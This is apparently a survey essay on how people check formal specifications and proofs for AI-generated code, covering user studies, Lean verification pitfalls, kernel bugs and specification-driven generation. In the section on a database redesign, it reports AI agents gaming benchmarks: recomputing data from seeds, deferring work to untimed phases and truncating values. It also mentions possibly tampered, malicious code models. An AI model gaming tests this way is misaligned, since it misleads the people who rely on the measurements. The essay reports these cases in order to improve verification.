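The formula would allow the light to turn on and off repeatedly before staying off, because `eventually` can refer to the last time it is on. If the light stood for charging a customer's credit card, the formula would allow ten charges. A reader with the same misconception as the people who wrote it would approve it.

Notation can mislead people even when it uses English words. In Electrum, the LTL tool the students used, `after` means "in the next state" and applies to one formula. Some students wrote "red after not red", as they would in English, and Electrum accepted it because it treated the spaces as "and". The maintainers of Alloy, the language Electrum extends, agreed to change this rule.

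### Judging plans for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on a task closer to approving a specification. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which can also express times and measurements. Each specification limited how the blue team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 specifications, deciding whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet it.

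Participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who said that all of them did would have been right about 50% of the time.

People approved specifications too readily. Most of their judgments were correct when a specification guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

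This bias weakens a reader's approval as evidence that a specification is right. Suppose that 80 of 100 AI-written specifications are right, and that a reader approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The reader then approves 72 right specifications and 12 wrong ones, so about 86% of the approved specifications are right, compared with 80% of the original 100.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the English, but neither format nor length significantly affected their accuracy, though all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

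Decoding the symbols is only the first step in judging a specification. A reader also has to work out what it allows and compare that with what people want. English wording helps mainly with the first step. For example, Siu and colleagues quote a formula from the research literature that includes this condition:

    G[470,491] (z < 1.69)

In English, the specification means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Anyone can understand that sentence, but only someone who knows what z measures can tell whether 1.69 is the right limit. An earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite found a similar pattern among students learning the specification language Z. The students were right 89% of the time about symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

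The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people through active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. Their follow-up paper, which has the same short title, *STL*, describes the logic as "still tricky" in its subtitle.

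The capture-the-flag results don't show how often a software engineer would misjudge a familiar system, because most participants had no background in formal methods and the game was new to all of them. But researchers who call formal specifications easy to interpret rarely have better evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

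### Asking about concrete examples

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, asks people about examples instead of showing them a formula. A model first writes many candidate programs and tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

    score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. If four programs pass and four fail, the score is 1, and the user's answer will eliminate half of the programs. If one passes and seven fail, the score is 1/7. TiCoder asks the user about the test with the highest score and discards the programs that disagree with the answer.

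In Lahiri's example, a user asks for code that finds the elements two lists share. TiCoder asks whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who says no has established that the result shouldn't contain duplicates, without having to think of the issue beforehand.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested this with 15 people. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three small Python tasks, each with a different assistant. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written four wrong programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to say which program, if any, was right.

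| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| First asks whether two tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First asks for the right output for two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. People also reported much less mental effort with either kind of question. But each percentage is based on only about 15 judgements, and the researchers had chosen tests that eliminated one or two wrong programs, so people who answered correctly had fewer programs left to compare.

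One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. They recommend letting users skip questions, because a wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program.

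A simulation shows how much pass-or-fail questions could help a user who always answers them correctly. On one set of Python problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time. One question raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 84%.

TiCoder can't find a misunderstanding that all the candidate programs share. If every candidate program for removing duplicates keeps one copy of each number, they all pass or all fail any given test. Every test then scores 0, so TiCoder can't pick out the one that would reveal the misunderstanding. Its questions also cover only a few inputs, and the participants were judging code, so the 84% doesn't measure how well people judge formal specifications.

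### Reading a program in structured English

Verifiable literate programming, which Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, presented in July, is meant for people who can't read code. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a Python program, and mostly fixed rules translate the program into structured English.
2. A model links each part of the request to the matching lines of the English version and highlights lines that may not fit.
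3. The user accepts a suggested correction, keeps the line as it is or explains what they want, and the system changes the program to match.
4. A model checker tests the program against properties taken from the approved English text, covering all possible runs up to a fixed limit.

The fixed rules matter because a summary written freely by a model could leave out the very detail that is wrong.

Yuan and colleagues examined about 200 bugs from each of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to see whether the bugs were visible in the English version. About 82% were, and for most of those, reading the faulty line and a few lines around it was enough. Almost half of the visible bugs came from requests that left something open, such as whether to drop certain records. The others often involved a missing or unnecessary step, a wrong operation or a wrong value. The bugs that weren't visible were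 typically about technical details of Python, such as the exact behaviour of a library function, which a non-programmer couldn't be expected to judge.

The people who classified the bugs were experienced programmers who had also seen the code and the error messages. Recognizing a known bug in a text is much easier than noticing an unknown one, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to the share users would find.

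In the main evaluation, the share of programs that passed all their tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%. Yuan and colleagues also report a user study in which their method offered a better balance between reviewing time and correct code. But a line-by-line translation is about as long as the program, so users depend on the highlighting to keep the work manageable. If the model misses a mismatch, users have no particular reason to look at that line.

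### Translating the formula back

People who can't read a formula can have a model translate it back into English. The claimcheck tool does this without showing the model the original requirement, according to *New open tool*, its makers' announcement. The tool then compares the translation with the requirement and flags differences.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add another step so that a solver can make the comparison:

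    rule in English → formula 1 → new English text → formula 2

The solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model looks for the first translation that changed the meaning and repairs it. In a test on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, between 45% and 67% of the formulas matched before any repairs, depending on the model and the area of law. When Claude Opus 4.6 did all the work, repairs raised the share to about 85% in both areas.

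One of the researchers then judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a minor error, as did three of the 11 that failed. Passing is a good sign that a formula is faithful to the law, though the sample is small. Failing is weaker evidence of an error, because the other eight formulas that failed were faithful. They probably failed because a later translation changed their meaning.

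The solver also can't detect a condition that disappears in the first translation. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless it is on the other side of a divided road. If formula 1 leaves out the exception, the new English text will too, and so will formula 2. The formulas then match even though both are wrong. Comparing the two English texts, as claimcheck does, could reveal the missing exception, but that comparison depends on a model's or a person's judgement instead of a solver's proof. Using both checks makes sense because they miss different errors.

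### Properties that programmers can run

Benjamin Pierce, one of the leaders of the DeepSpec project, proposes using a more familiar kind of specification. Pierce (2026), in *Properties for the People*, argues that English is too imprecise for telling AI agents what to build, and suggests properties that a computer can run. A property is an ordinary function that returns true or false, such as this one for a function that reverses a list:

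    reverse(reverse(list)) == list

A testing tool runs the property on many random lists and looks for one that makes it false. If `reverse` loses an item, the tool might report the list 1, 2 as a counterexample. Programmers don't need to learn a new notation, and a failure gives them a concrete case to think about. But a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies this property, so someone still has to notice what the specification leaves out.

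Many programmers already test code against properties it should satisfy. Hypothesis, a Python tool for this, gets more than four million downloads a week. Pierce still considers writing properties the main challenge, because it takes abstract thinking and doesn't suit every situation. Developers at the trading firm Jane Street mostly used a few patterns, such as comparing two implementations or checking that decoding reverses encoding. Tools also need good generators of random inputs. Random bytes, for instance, almost never form a valid security certificate, so they would barely test how a program processes valid ones. Pierce thinks AI can help with this work but doesn't want it to write specifications on its own.

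### Specifications of realistic size

The four aids suit different readers and ask different things of them.

| Aid | Best suited to | What the reader does | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiCoder | Programmers, and perhaps domain experts who can work out examples | Answers a few questions about inputs and outputs | Single Python functions |
| Verifiable literate programming | Domain experts who don't program | Reviews highlighted lines and explains what they want | Python benchmark tasks |
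| Round-trip translation | Proof experts with many formulas to check | Inspects formulas that don't match | One legal rule at a time |
| Executable properties | Programmers | Writes or reviews properties and input generators | A 3,000-page standard for car software |

Real specifications are much larger than most of these examples. The seL4 specification has about 4,900 lines, and the proofs about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted text. Readers of such documents have to remember definitions from many pages earlier and notice when two parts conflict. Amrollahi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by treating every rule as self-contained, although laws often refer to one another. Their formulas also share a vocabulary of nearly 200 defined terms, and an error in one definition could affect many rules.

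The car software standard, AUTOSAR, is the exception. Engineers at Quviq, a company that specializes in this kind of testing, turned it into executable properties and found more than 200 faults, including over 100 inconsistencies in the standard itself. This shows that specialists can use properties to find errors in a very long document, but not how many errors a reader would notice in the properties themselves.

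The human-written reference specifications in the CLEVER collection are small, and half of them were faulty, which gives some reason for concern about large ones. A more direct test, which none of the studies described here ran, would be to plant errors in a specification of several thousand lines and count how many each kind of reader finds with and without these aids.

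## What a short specification can leave unguarded

A reader can interpret every word of a one-line theorem correctly and still expect more protection than it gives. A word may have an unusual definition, the specification may permit harmful behavior, or the program may run under conditions that the proof doesn't cover. People can guard against all three problems, but most of the safeguards make the specification longer.

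### Proofs that 2 + 2 = 5

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents seven tiny Lean files. Lean's ordinary build command accepts all seven, though five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is a prime number. Sonny then ran three more checks: listing the axioms a proof relies on, rerunning Lean's official proof checker on the stored proof, and using nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust.

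| Theorem | Trick | Axiom list | Official checker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | None | Empty | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Assumes the result as an axiom | Shows the axiom | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Puts a placeholder where the proof should be | Shows the placeholder | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Turns the checker off during the build | Empty | Rejects | Rejects |
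| 2 + 2 = 5 | Uses a number system that contains only 0 | Normal | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Redefines "+" to add one extra | Empty | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 is prime | Defines "prime" without requiring at least 2 | Normal | Accepts | Accepts |

The last three proofs are valid. In a system whose only number is 0, "2" and "5" are both names for 0, so the equation is true. Only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

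The same can happen by accident in software. If the definition of "in order" accepted every list, a sorting program that returned its input unchanged would meet the one-line specification of sorting.

An easy defence is to prove a few simple facts about each definition, as in the small test proofs for the AutoCLRS textbook project. Trying to prove that 1 is not prime would have taken one extra line and exposed the faulty definition of "prime".

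### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask when someone reports that Lean has checked a theorem. They appear in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the website Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies them to its own proofs:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in ordinary language?
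2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
4. Does a second checker accept it?

The first can take the most reading. Buzzard gives the example of a file that states the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. An AI system from the company Axiom proved it. The file imports more than 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main mathematics library.

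Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a theorem that only requires the list to be complete would still hold if the list contained an extra group.

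Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the accompanying text. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October 2026 that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. Artificial Wasteland found 13 statements on its own pages that went beyond what its 26 Lean files prove, although six checkers accepted all 26 files.

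A difference can also lie in an assumption. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid motion doesn't correspond to the written proof. According to Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, the Lean version needs a stronger assumption in one place, and so proves less, and it reasons differently in another. For software, different reasoning would do no harm, because users only need the theorem to be true, but a stronger assumption could mean that the theorem doesn't cover some of their inputs.

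### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Buzzard's fourth question guards against bugs in the proof checker, which Lean's developers call the kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

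The disproof was wrong. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement can be proved. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The bug concerned data types defined inside other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel creates a helper type to process such a definition. If a parameter didn't appear in the data, the helper type omitted it, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could use an invalid expression as that parameter and derive a contradiction. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, but the disproof sent its definition to the kernel directly.

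Nanoda did check that expression, but an unrelated bug made it accept the one in the disproof. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had adapted that part of Lean's code.

A second checker adds protection as long as its developers write it independently and keep it up to date. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers, and wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which the team had found with help from an OpenAI researcher and an AI specialized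 in cybersecurity. Nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

By October, Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Assuming that set theory is consistent, the proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a proof of "false". It doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to make a Rust version, which is unlikely to be affected by the same compiler bugs.

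Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a tiny fake proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The security company Trail of Bits produced it by exploiting a flaw in how Lean extracted pieces of text.

Running more checkers takes computing time but adds nothing to the specification. It also doesn't protect against a wrong definition, since every checker will use the same one.

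### A program that outputs the secret

A specification can have sound definitions and a correct proof and still permit a leak. Suppose a program knows a secret bit, and its specification is:

    the output is 0 or 1

Each program in the table meets this specification.

| Program | Possible outputs if the secret is 0 | Possible outputs if the secret is 1 | Reveals the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
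| Tosses a fair coin | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | no |
| Outputs the secret | 0 | 1 | yes |

The specification allows the same outputs for both secrets, so a reader would see no leak in it. But refinement lets a program produce only some of the allowed outputs, and the third program produces different ones for each secret. An implementation of seL4 could have done the same with its choice of threads.

A requirement such as "never output 7" still holds after refinement, because removing allowed outputs can't introduce a 7. Secrecy may not, because it depends on whether the program behaves the same way with one secret as with another. A program that removes different outputs in the two cases creates a difference that the specification didn't have.

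One repair is to make the specification deterministic, for example by requiring the output to be 0. This doesn't lengthen the specification. If a specification fixes the output for every input, the output can reveal only what a reader can already see in the specification. But the programmer then loses useful choices, such as returning a query's results in whatever order is fastest to produce.

The other repair is an information-flow requirement, which has the same form as Granite's theorem about timing:

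    for every public input and any two secrets A and B:
      output(public, A) = output(public, B)

This requirement still lets the programmer choose between always outputting 0 and always outputting 1. It takes one line to state, plus a list of which data is secret, and proving it requires comparing two runs of the program. It also rules out the harmless coin toss, unless the result counts as a public input.

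Requiring only that the same outputs be *possible* for either secret would allow the coin toss but would be too weak. A program that outputs the secret bit 90% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise would meet this requirement, since both outputs are possible for either secret. But anyone who guesses that the output is the secret will be right 90% of the time.

In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala recommends making the top-level specification deterministic where leaks matter and leaving choices open inside the system. For instance, a memory allocator may place data at any free address, as long as the code that uses the allocator never reveals the address. If that code printed an address, the proof that the system meets its deterministic top-level specification would fail.

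Chlipala also suggests a test for any specification: imagine that your biggest competitor gets to write any program that meets it.

### The database that recomputed its data

AI agents already behave somewhat like that competitor when people ask them for speed. The example of the agent that made a database six times faster comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a system in which Claude repeatedly redesigns a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request.

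Speed jumped after about 12 rounds without progress. A surprised reviewer found a random-number generator in the code that reads data. The agent had noticed that the benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. All the results were right, so the tests passed.

This trick fooled tests, and a proof of a very short specification would have exposed it:

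    for every key k and value v:
      after write(k, v), read(k) returns v until the next write to k

There are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte seeds but 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values of 100 bytes, so most values have no seed that produces them. The words "for every value" are enough to close this gap.

Other shortcuts are harder to classify. In a test with recorded data from Meta, the agent used the last few binary digits of each key to choose where to store its value. With eight places, keys 3 and 11 would both go to place 3, and one would overwrite the other. This never happened in the test because the keys were consecutive whole numbers. The design is a legitimate optimization if the specification guarantees consecutive keys, and a serious bug otherwise.

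Claude Code without the team's extra safeguards found a shortcut that the specification above wouldn't rule out. It put off updating its index until the untimed part of the test. The results were still correct, but the speed measurement was misleading. To rule this out, the specification would need to include a deadline for index updates.

The short specification also doesn't cover a power cut. A store that keeps everything in memory meets it until the computer shuts down.

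### Memory, disks and other programs

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap, neither of which a proof closes. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down, while a model gap is a difference between the conditions that a proof or test assumes and those the program will meet.

Requirements can grow even for a very simple component. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must output their sum modulo 256, so 200 + 100 gives 44. This specification is complete if only the result matters. If timing, power consumption, temperature or faults also matter, each needs its own requirement and its own description of the hardware.

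Short specifications often leave out details about memory use. Liu and colleagues gave their agent a memory budget of 8 GB. Its first workable program used all 8 GB before it had any work to do, which left no room for temporary data, and it crashed within 30 seconds of the start of the test. After the team added one field for spare memory to the specification, the agent left about 15% free. Proving that a program stays within such a limit also requires defining how much memory each operation uses.

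For disks, the main risk is a false assumption. A proof that data survives a crash may assume that a "flush" command returns only after the data is safely on the disk. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a real device may not behave this way, in which case the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that computer.

Other programs can break assumptions too. Tolmach and Klaus list questions people must answer before they can prove anything about a queue shared by several threads, including whether a memory request can fail, which operations happen in a single step, and whether a function that the queue calls can call the queue back. Suppose a queue with one item checks that it isn't empty, calls another function, and then removes the item. If that function calls the queue back and removes the item first, the queue will try to remove an item from an empty list. A proof that assumes no such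 calls will miss the error.

A correct assumption can also become wrong later. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a driver update that leaves a program too little memory on a graphics processor. They recommend monitoring each important assumption while the program runs, so that operators can stop or replace the program when an assumption fails. This works only for assumptions that someone has written down and that software can monitor.

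### When the proof is about a model of the code

Some proofs are about a separately written model of a program instead of the program itself. If the model leaves out an error case, as the Lean copy of Python's JSON encoder did, the proof won't reveal the omission.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code with fixed rules based on a formal definition of the programming language. These rules can contain mistakes, but correcting a rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas correcting one AI translation helps only that program.

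It takes less work to compare the model and the program on generated inputs, as the SWE-Proof and CPython teams did. This adds nothing to the specification, but it works only if the model can run. If the model is deliberately abstract, such as the design of a network protocol, people need an argument that the code refines it.

### What each safeguard adds to the specification

| Gap | Safeguard | Addition to the specification |
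|---|---|---|
| Wrong definition | Shared, tested definitions | A few simple facts per definition, plus every definition the library lacks |
| Bug in the proof checker | Several independent checkers | Nothing |
| Leak through an open choice | Deterministic specification | One clause for each choice |
| Leak through an open choice | Information-flow requirement | One line and a list of secrets |
| Results right only for test data | Requirement for every input | A few words |
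| Too little memory | Limit with some to spare | One or two lines, plus a definition of memory use |
| Data lost in a crash | Rule for which writes survive | A few lines, plus a model of the disk |
| Leak through timing | Contract with the processor | About 700 lines for Granite's small part of RISC-V |
| Model doesn't match the code | Translation by fixed rules | Definition of the programming language |
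| Model doesn't match the code | Comparison on generated inputs | Nothing |

The requirements for a single program mostly stay short. The long additions describe processors, disks and languages, so many programs can share them. Proofs about the layers below can also remove some of these descriptions from the trusted base. For a key-value store, a specification that covers everything in the table might need a page of requirements specific to the store and thousands of lines of shared definitions. The specific requirements could be much longer for an unusual program with its own data format and rules.

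Additional requirements and additional assumptions also carry different risks:

    add a requirement T:   S and T        fewer programs qualify
    add an assumption A:   if A, then S   more programs qualify

Here S is the original specification. A mistake in T can't let through a program that S would have rejected. If someone mistypes a memory limit of 6.8 GB as 68 GB, the limit is useless, but the store still has to return the right values. If they type 0.68 GB, the proof will probably fail, and someone will notice.

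A mistake in a specification's assumptions can remove protection that its requirements gave. Suppose a specification should assume that values have at most 100 bytes, but someone types 10. A store that cuts off everything after the tenth byte can then be proved correct. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code produced a similar store, which shortened values to fit a fixed space. A reviewer who has time for only part of a specification should therefore start with the assumptions and definitions, even though the requirements are usually easier to read.

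## Designing software so that nobody needs to read the generated code

If a specification rules out every program that people would object to, it doesn't matter which of the remaining programs they run. Adam Chlipala concludes in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that companies should treat code as disposable. They would keep their specifications and generate new code whenever they need it, much as a database makes a new plan for an old query.

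### From a changed requirement to new code

Take a service for booking meeting rooms. Its specification might begin like this:

    book(room, start, end)      requires start < end
      an existing booking of the room overlaps  ->  answer "taken", change nothing
      no existing booking overlaps              ->  answer "booked", add the booking

    list(room)
      answer with all bookings of the room, in any order; change nothing

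The workflow has five steps:

1. People write the specification, or have an AI model draft it, and review it. They keep it under version control, which records every change.
2. A generator, usually an AI agent, writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.
3. A proof checker that the generator can't tamper with accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the generator tries again.
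4. The company runs the accepted code without anyone reading it.
5. When requirements change, people edit and review the specification, and the generator starts over.

Suppose the company wants 15 minutes for cleaning between bookings. Someone changes "overlaps" to "overlaps or is less than 15 minutes away" in two lines of the specification. Reviewers have to read only those two lines, even though the generator may replace the entire program.

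People sometimes also have to tell the generator how to do something, such as which algorithm to use, and Chlipala would keep those instructions under version control too. The generator doesn't have to produce the same program every time. Testing would focus on the boundary with other systems, because a proof can't show that the specification describes those systems correctly.

Some projects already divide the work in roughly this way. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, largely wrote the specifications of a small data structure by hand and relied heavily on AI for the proofs. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026) describes a much larger program that finds unsafe uses of memory in Rust code. People wrote the program, the definitions, the theorem statements and a paper proof of about 100 pages, and GPT-6 Astra generated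 the Rocq proofs. In the full workflow, the generator would write the program too.

Kleppmann's comparison with compilers, whose machine code programmers rarely read, supports Chlipala's proposal only up to a point. Many people use the same compiler, so someone has probably already run into its worst bugs, but a newly generated booking service has had no users. A proof for each generated program makes up for this lack of earlier use, while tests do so only partly.

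Source code also determines most of what users can observe, apart from speed, so recompiling it seldom surprises them. The booking specification, however, leaves the order of the list open, so regenerating the code may change that order. And a compiler can translate almost any valid program in seconds or minutes, while a generator may search for hours without finding a program that meets the specification.

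### Letting a competitor write the program

A specification passes Chlipala's competitor test if you would accept any program that satisfies it, even one written by your biggest competitor. If the specification passes, you don't need to read the code. The table applies the test to the booking service.

| What the competitor's program might do | Does the specification forbid it? | Possible repair |
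|---|---|---|
| Give one room to two groups at the same time | yes | none needed |
| Answer "taken" when the room is free | yes | none needed |
| Take a week to answer | no | a time limit |
| Lose all bookings in a power cut | no | a rule for what must survive |
| Send the competitor a copy of every booking | no | a limit on what the service may send |
| List the bookings in a random order | no | none, if nobody needs a fixed order |

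The last row is slack that the company may be happy to allow, unless the order could reveal a secret.

Tests alone can't rule out harmful behavior in code written by a competitor. A competitor who knows the tests can write a program that passes them but does something harmful on every other input. If the tests are secret, the competitor can still make the program misbehave only in rare cases that the tests are unlikely to include.

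Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a project that nearly runs this test in practice. Paradigm, an investment firm, is building a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It accepts contributions from people it doesn't trust, because Lean can check whether they are correct. One of the first tasks is to settle on an exact definition of Solidity that won't change, which makes sense because a hostile contributor could exploit any gap in it.

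The model that generates the code could be malicious. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, recalls Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture on a compiler that inserts malicious code into later versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code. Someone who tampered with an AI model could similarly affect every program it writes. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version and logging everything the model does. A proof offers stronger protection because the checker rejects any code that violates the specification, but a malicious model can still add harmful behavior that the specification doesn't rule out.

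### Programs that people have generated and tested

The most ambitious attempts to generate systems from specifications have used tests and AI reviewers instead of proofs. *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* describes one of them, SpecFS, an AI-generated file system with about 4,300 lines of C in 45 modules. Its developers wanted to reduce the work of maintaining file systems. They examined 3,157 changes to Linux's ext4 and found that 82.4% fixed bugs or maintained the code, while only 5.1% added features.

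The specification of a SpecFS module describes what its functions do, how it connects to other modules and, where necessary, which locks it must use when several programs access a file at once. The text is structured English, with formulas where words would be vague. For example, after a write, the size of a file must be

    max(old size, starting position + number of bytes written)

Writing 20 bytes at position 90 of a 100-byte file extends the file to 110 bytes, while writing them at position 10 leaves its size unchanged.

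The developers used DeepSeek V3.1 to test how much each part of the specification, and the AI reviewer, contributed:

| What the model received | Correct modules without locking (of 40) | Correct modules with locking (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the functions | 12 | 0 |
| The same, plus connections between modules | 40 | 0 |
| The same, plus rules for locks | 40 | 4 |
| The same, plus an AI reviewer | 40 | 5 |

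Most of the early failures came from modules that didn't fit together. The complete file system failed 64 of 754 standard tests, each time because it lacked a feature the test required.

Developers add features by changing the specification. One change made SpecFS store files as runs of neighbouring blocks instead of single blocks. The generator rewrote the lowest affected modules first and worked upwards until it reached a module whose guarantees to the rest of the system stayed the same. No module above that point had to change. In a trial with four students, making the change through the specification took 1.5 hours, compared with 4.5 hours for changing the code by hand.

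SpecFS keeps its files in memory and doesn't deal with crashes, so it avoids some of the hardest parts of a file system. *OSFoundry* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a whole operating system, with a specification of about 8,000 lines. The system starts up and passes all 70 functional tests, and changes to the specification later gave it a graphical interface. Zhang and colleagues state that the system has no machine-checked proof. Their agents may also revise the specification when testing shows that it doesn't match the code. This can correct a bad specification, but an agent could also remove a requirement that is hard to meet, so people have to review those revisions.

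Monperrus tried the idea on a much smaller program by giving Claude Code a 926-word English specification, written by an AI model, for a coding agent. Claude Code produced the agent as a single Python file, and that agent then wrote a second agent from the same specification. Monperrus argues that the specification is therefore the product worth keeping and that teams could leave the generated files out of version control. But Monperrus compared both programs with the specification by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that people can skip this check. A hostile programmer could also do a lot of damage with an agent that can change files, and a 926-word English specification is unlikely to rule all of it out.

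ShellSyntaxTree is in daily use, even though its developer, Aaron Stannard, rarely reads the code. As Stannard explains in *Software 2.0*, it analyses commands for Netclaw, an AI assistant that acts on its user's computer. If a command matches a pattern that the user has approved, such as `git pull`, Netclaw runs it without asking. ShellSyntaxTree extracts the pattern, so if it makes a mistake, Netclaw might run a command that nobody approved.

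Stannard works on the specifications and examples and once left OpenAI's Codex working on the code alone for about two and a half days. After each change, the program analyses thousands of commands, many of them collected from real use, in under a minute. Stannard gives three reasons why this works:

- The task is narrow, and the program may give up with a warning when a command is too complicated.
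- Checking the results is cheap.
- Stannard also develops Netclaw, so new mistakes come to light quickly and become new tests.

This is large-scale testing, although Stannard calls it verification, and new versions sometimes break things that used to work. An attacker would look for a command that the program misreads and that isn't in the collection. Stannard thinks people should still read most AI-written code, because few projects meet all three conditions.

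### A generated program with a proof

The verified Python interpreter that Claude wrote in Rust for Anthropic's October 2026 report comes closer to the full workflow, because its code was new and came with a proof. Anthropic also ran 1.7 million random programs, according to OpenNET. These tests would be a poor substitute for the proof. Suppose the interpreter made a mistake for only one 32-bit number, and each test tried one 32-bit number at random. There are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, so the 1.7 million tests would have about a 0.04% chance of finding the mistake. A proof about every 32-bit number couldn't succeed while the mistake was there. But a few of the random programs still gave different results than in CPython, so a company that switched all its Python software to the new interpreter might notice differences despite the proof.

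### Features that nobody promised

If a program has enough users, somebody will come to depend on almost anything it does, whether or not its developers promised it. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. Suppose the first version of the booking service happened to list bookings by starting time, and a screen in the lobby shows the first one as the next meeting. A new version lists them in a different order, which the specification allows, and the screen shows the wrong meeting.

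Chlipala's main reply is that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help people avoid them. One way is to vary such features on purpose. If the service shuffled its list every time, whoever programmed the screen would notice at once and sort the bookings. The Go programming language varies the order of its lookup tables in this way.

Chlipala also suggests checking a new version against the code of its known users. A proof about the lobby screen would fail if it relied on an order that the specification doesn't guarantee. This works for users that are programs, including AI agents, but Chlipala considers how to do the same for people an open research question.

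Alternatively, developers can prove that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. People may then have to define "the same" only once for a whole class of changes. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean this way, with about two person-days of work. However, requiring identical behavior also preserves every old mistake and gives the generator much less freedom.

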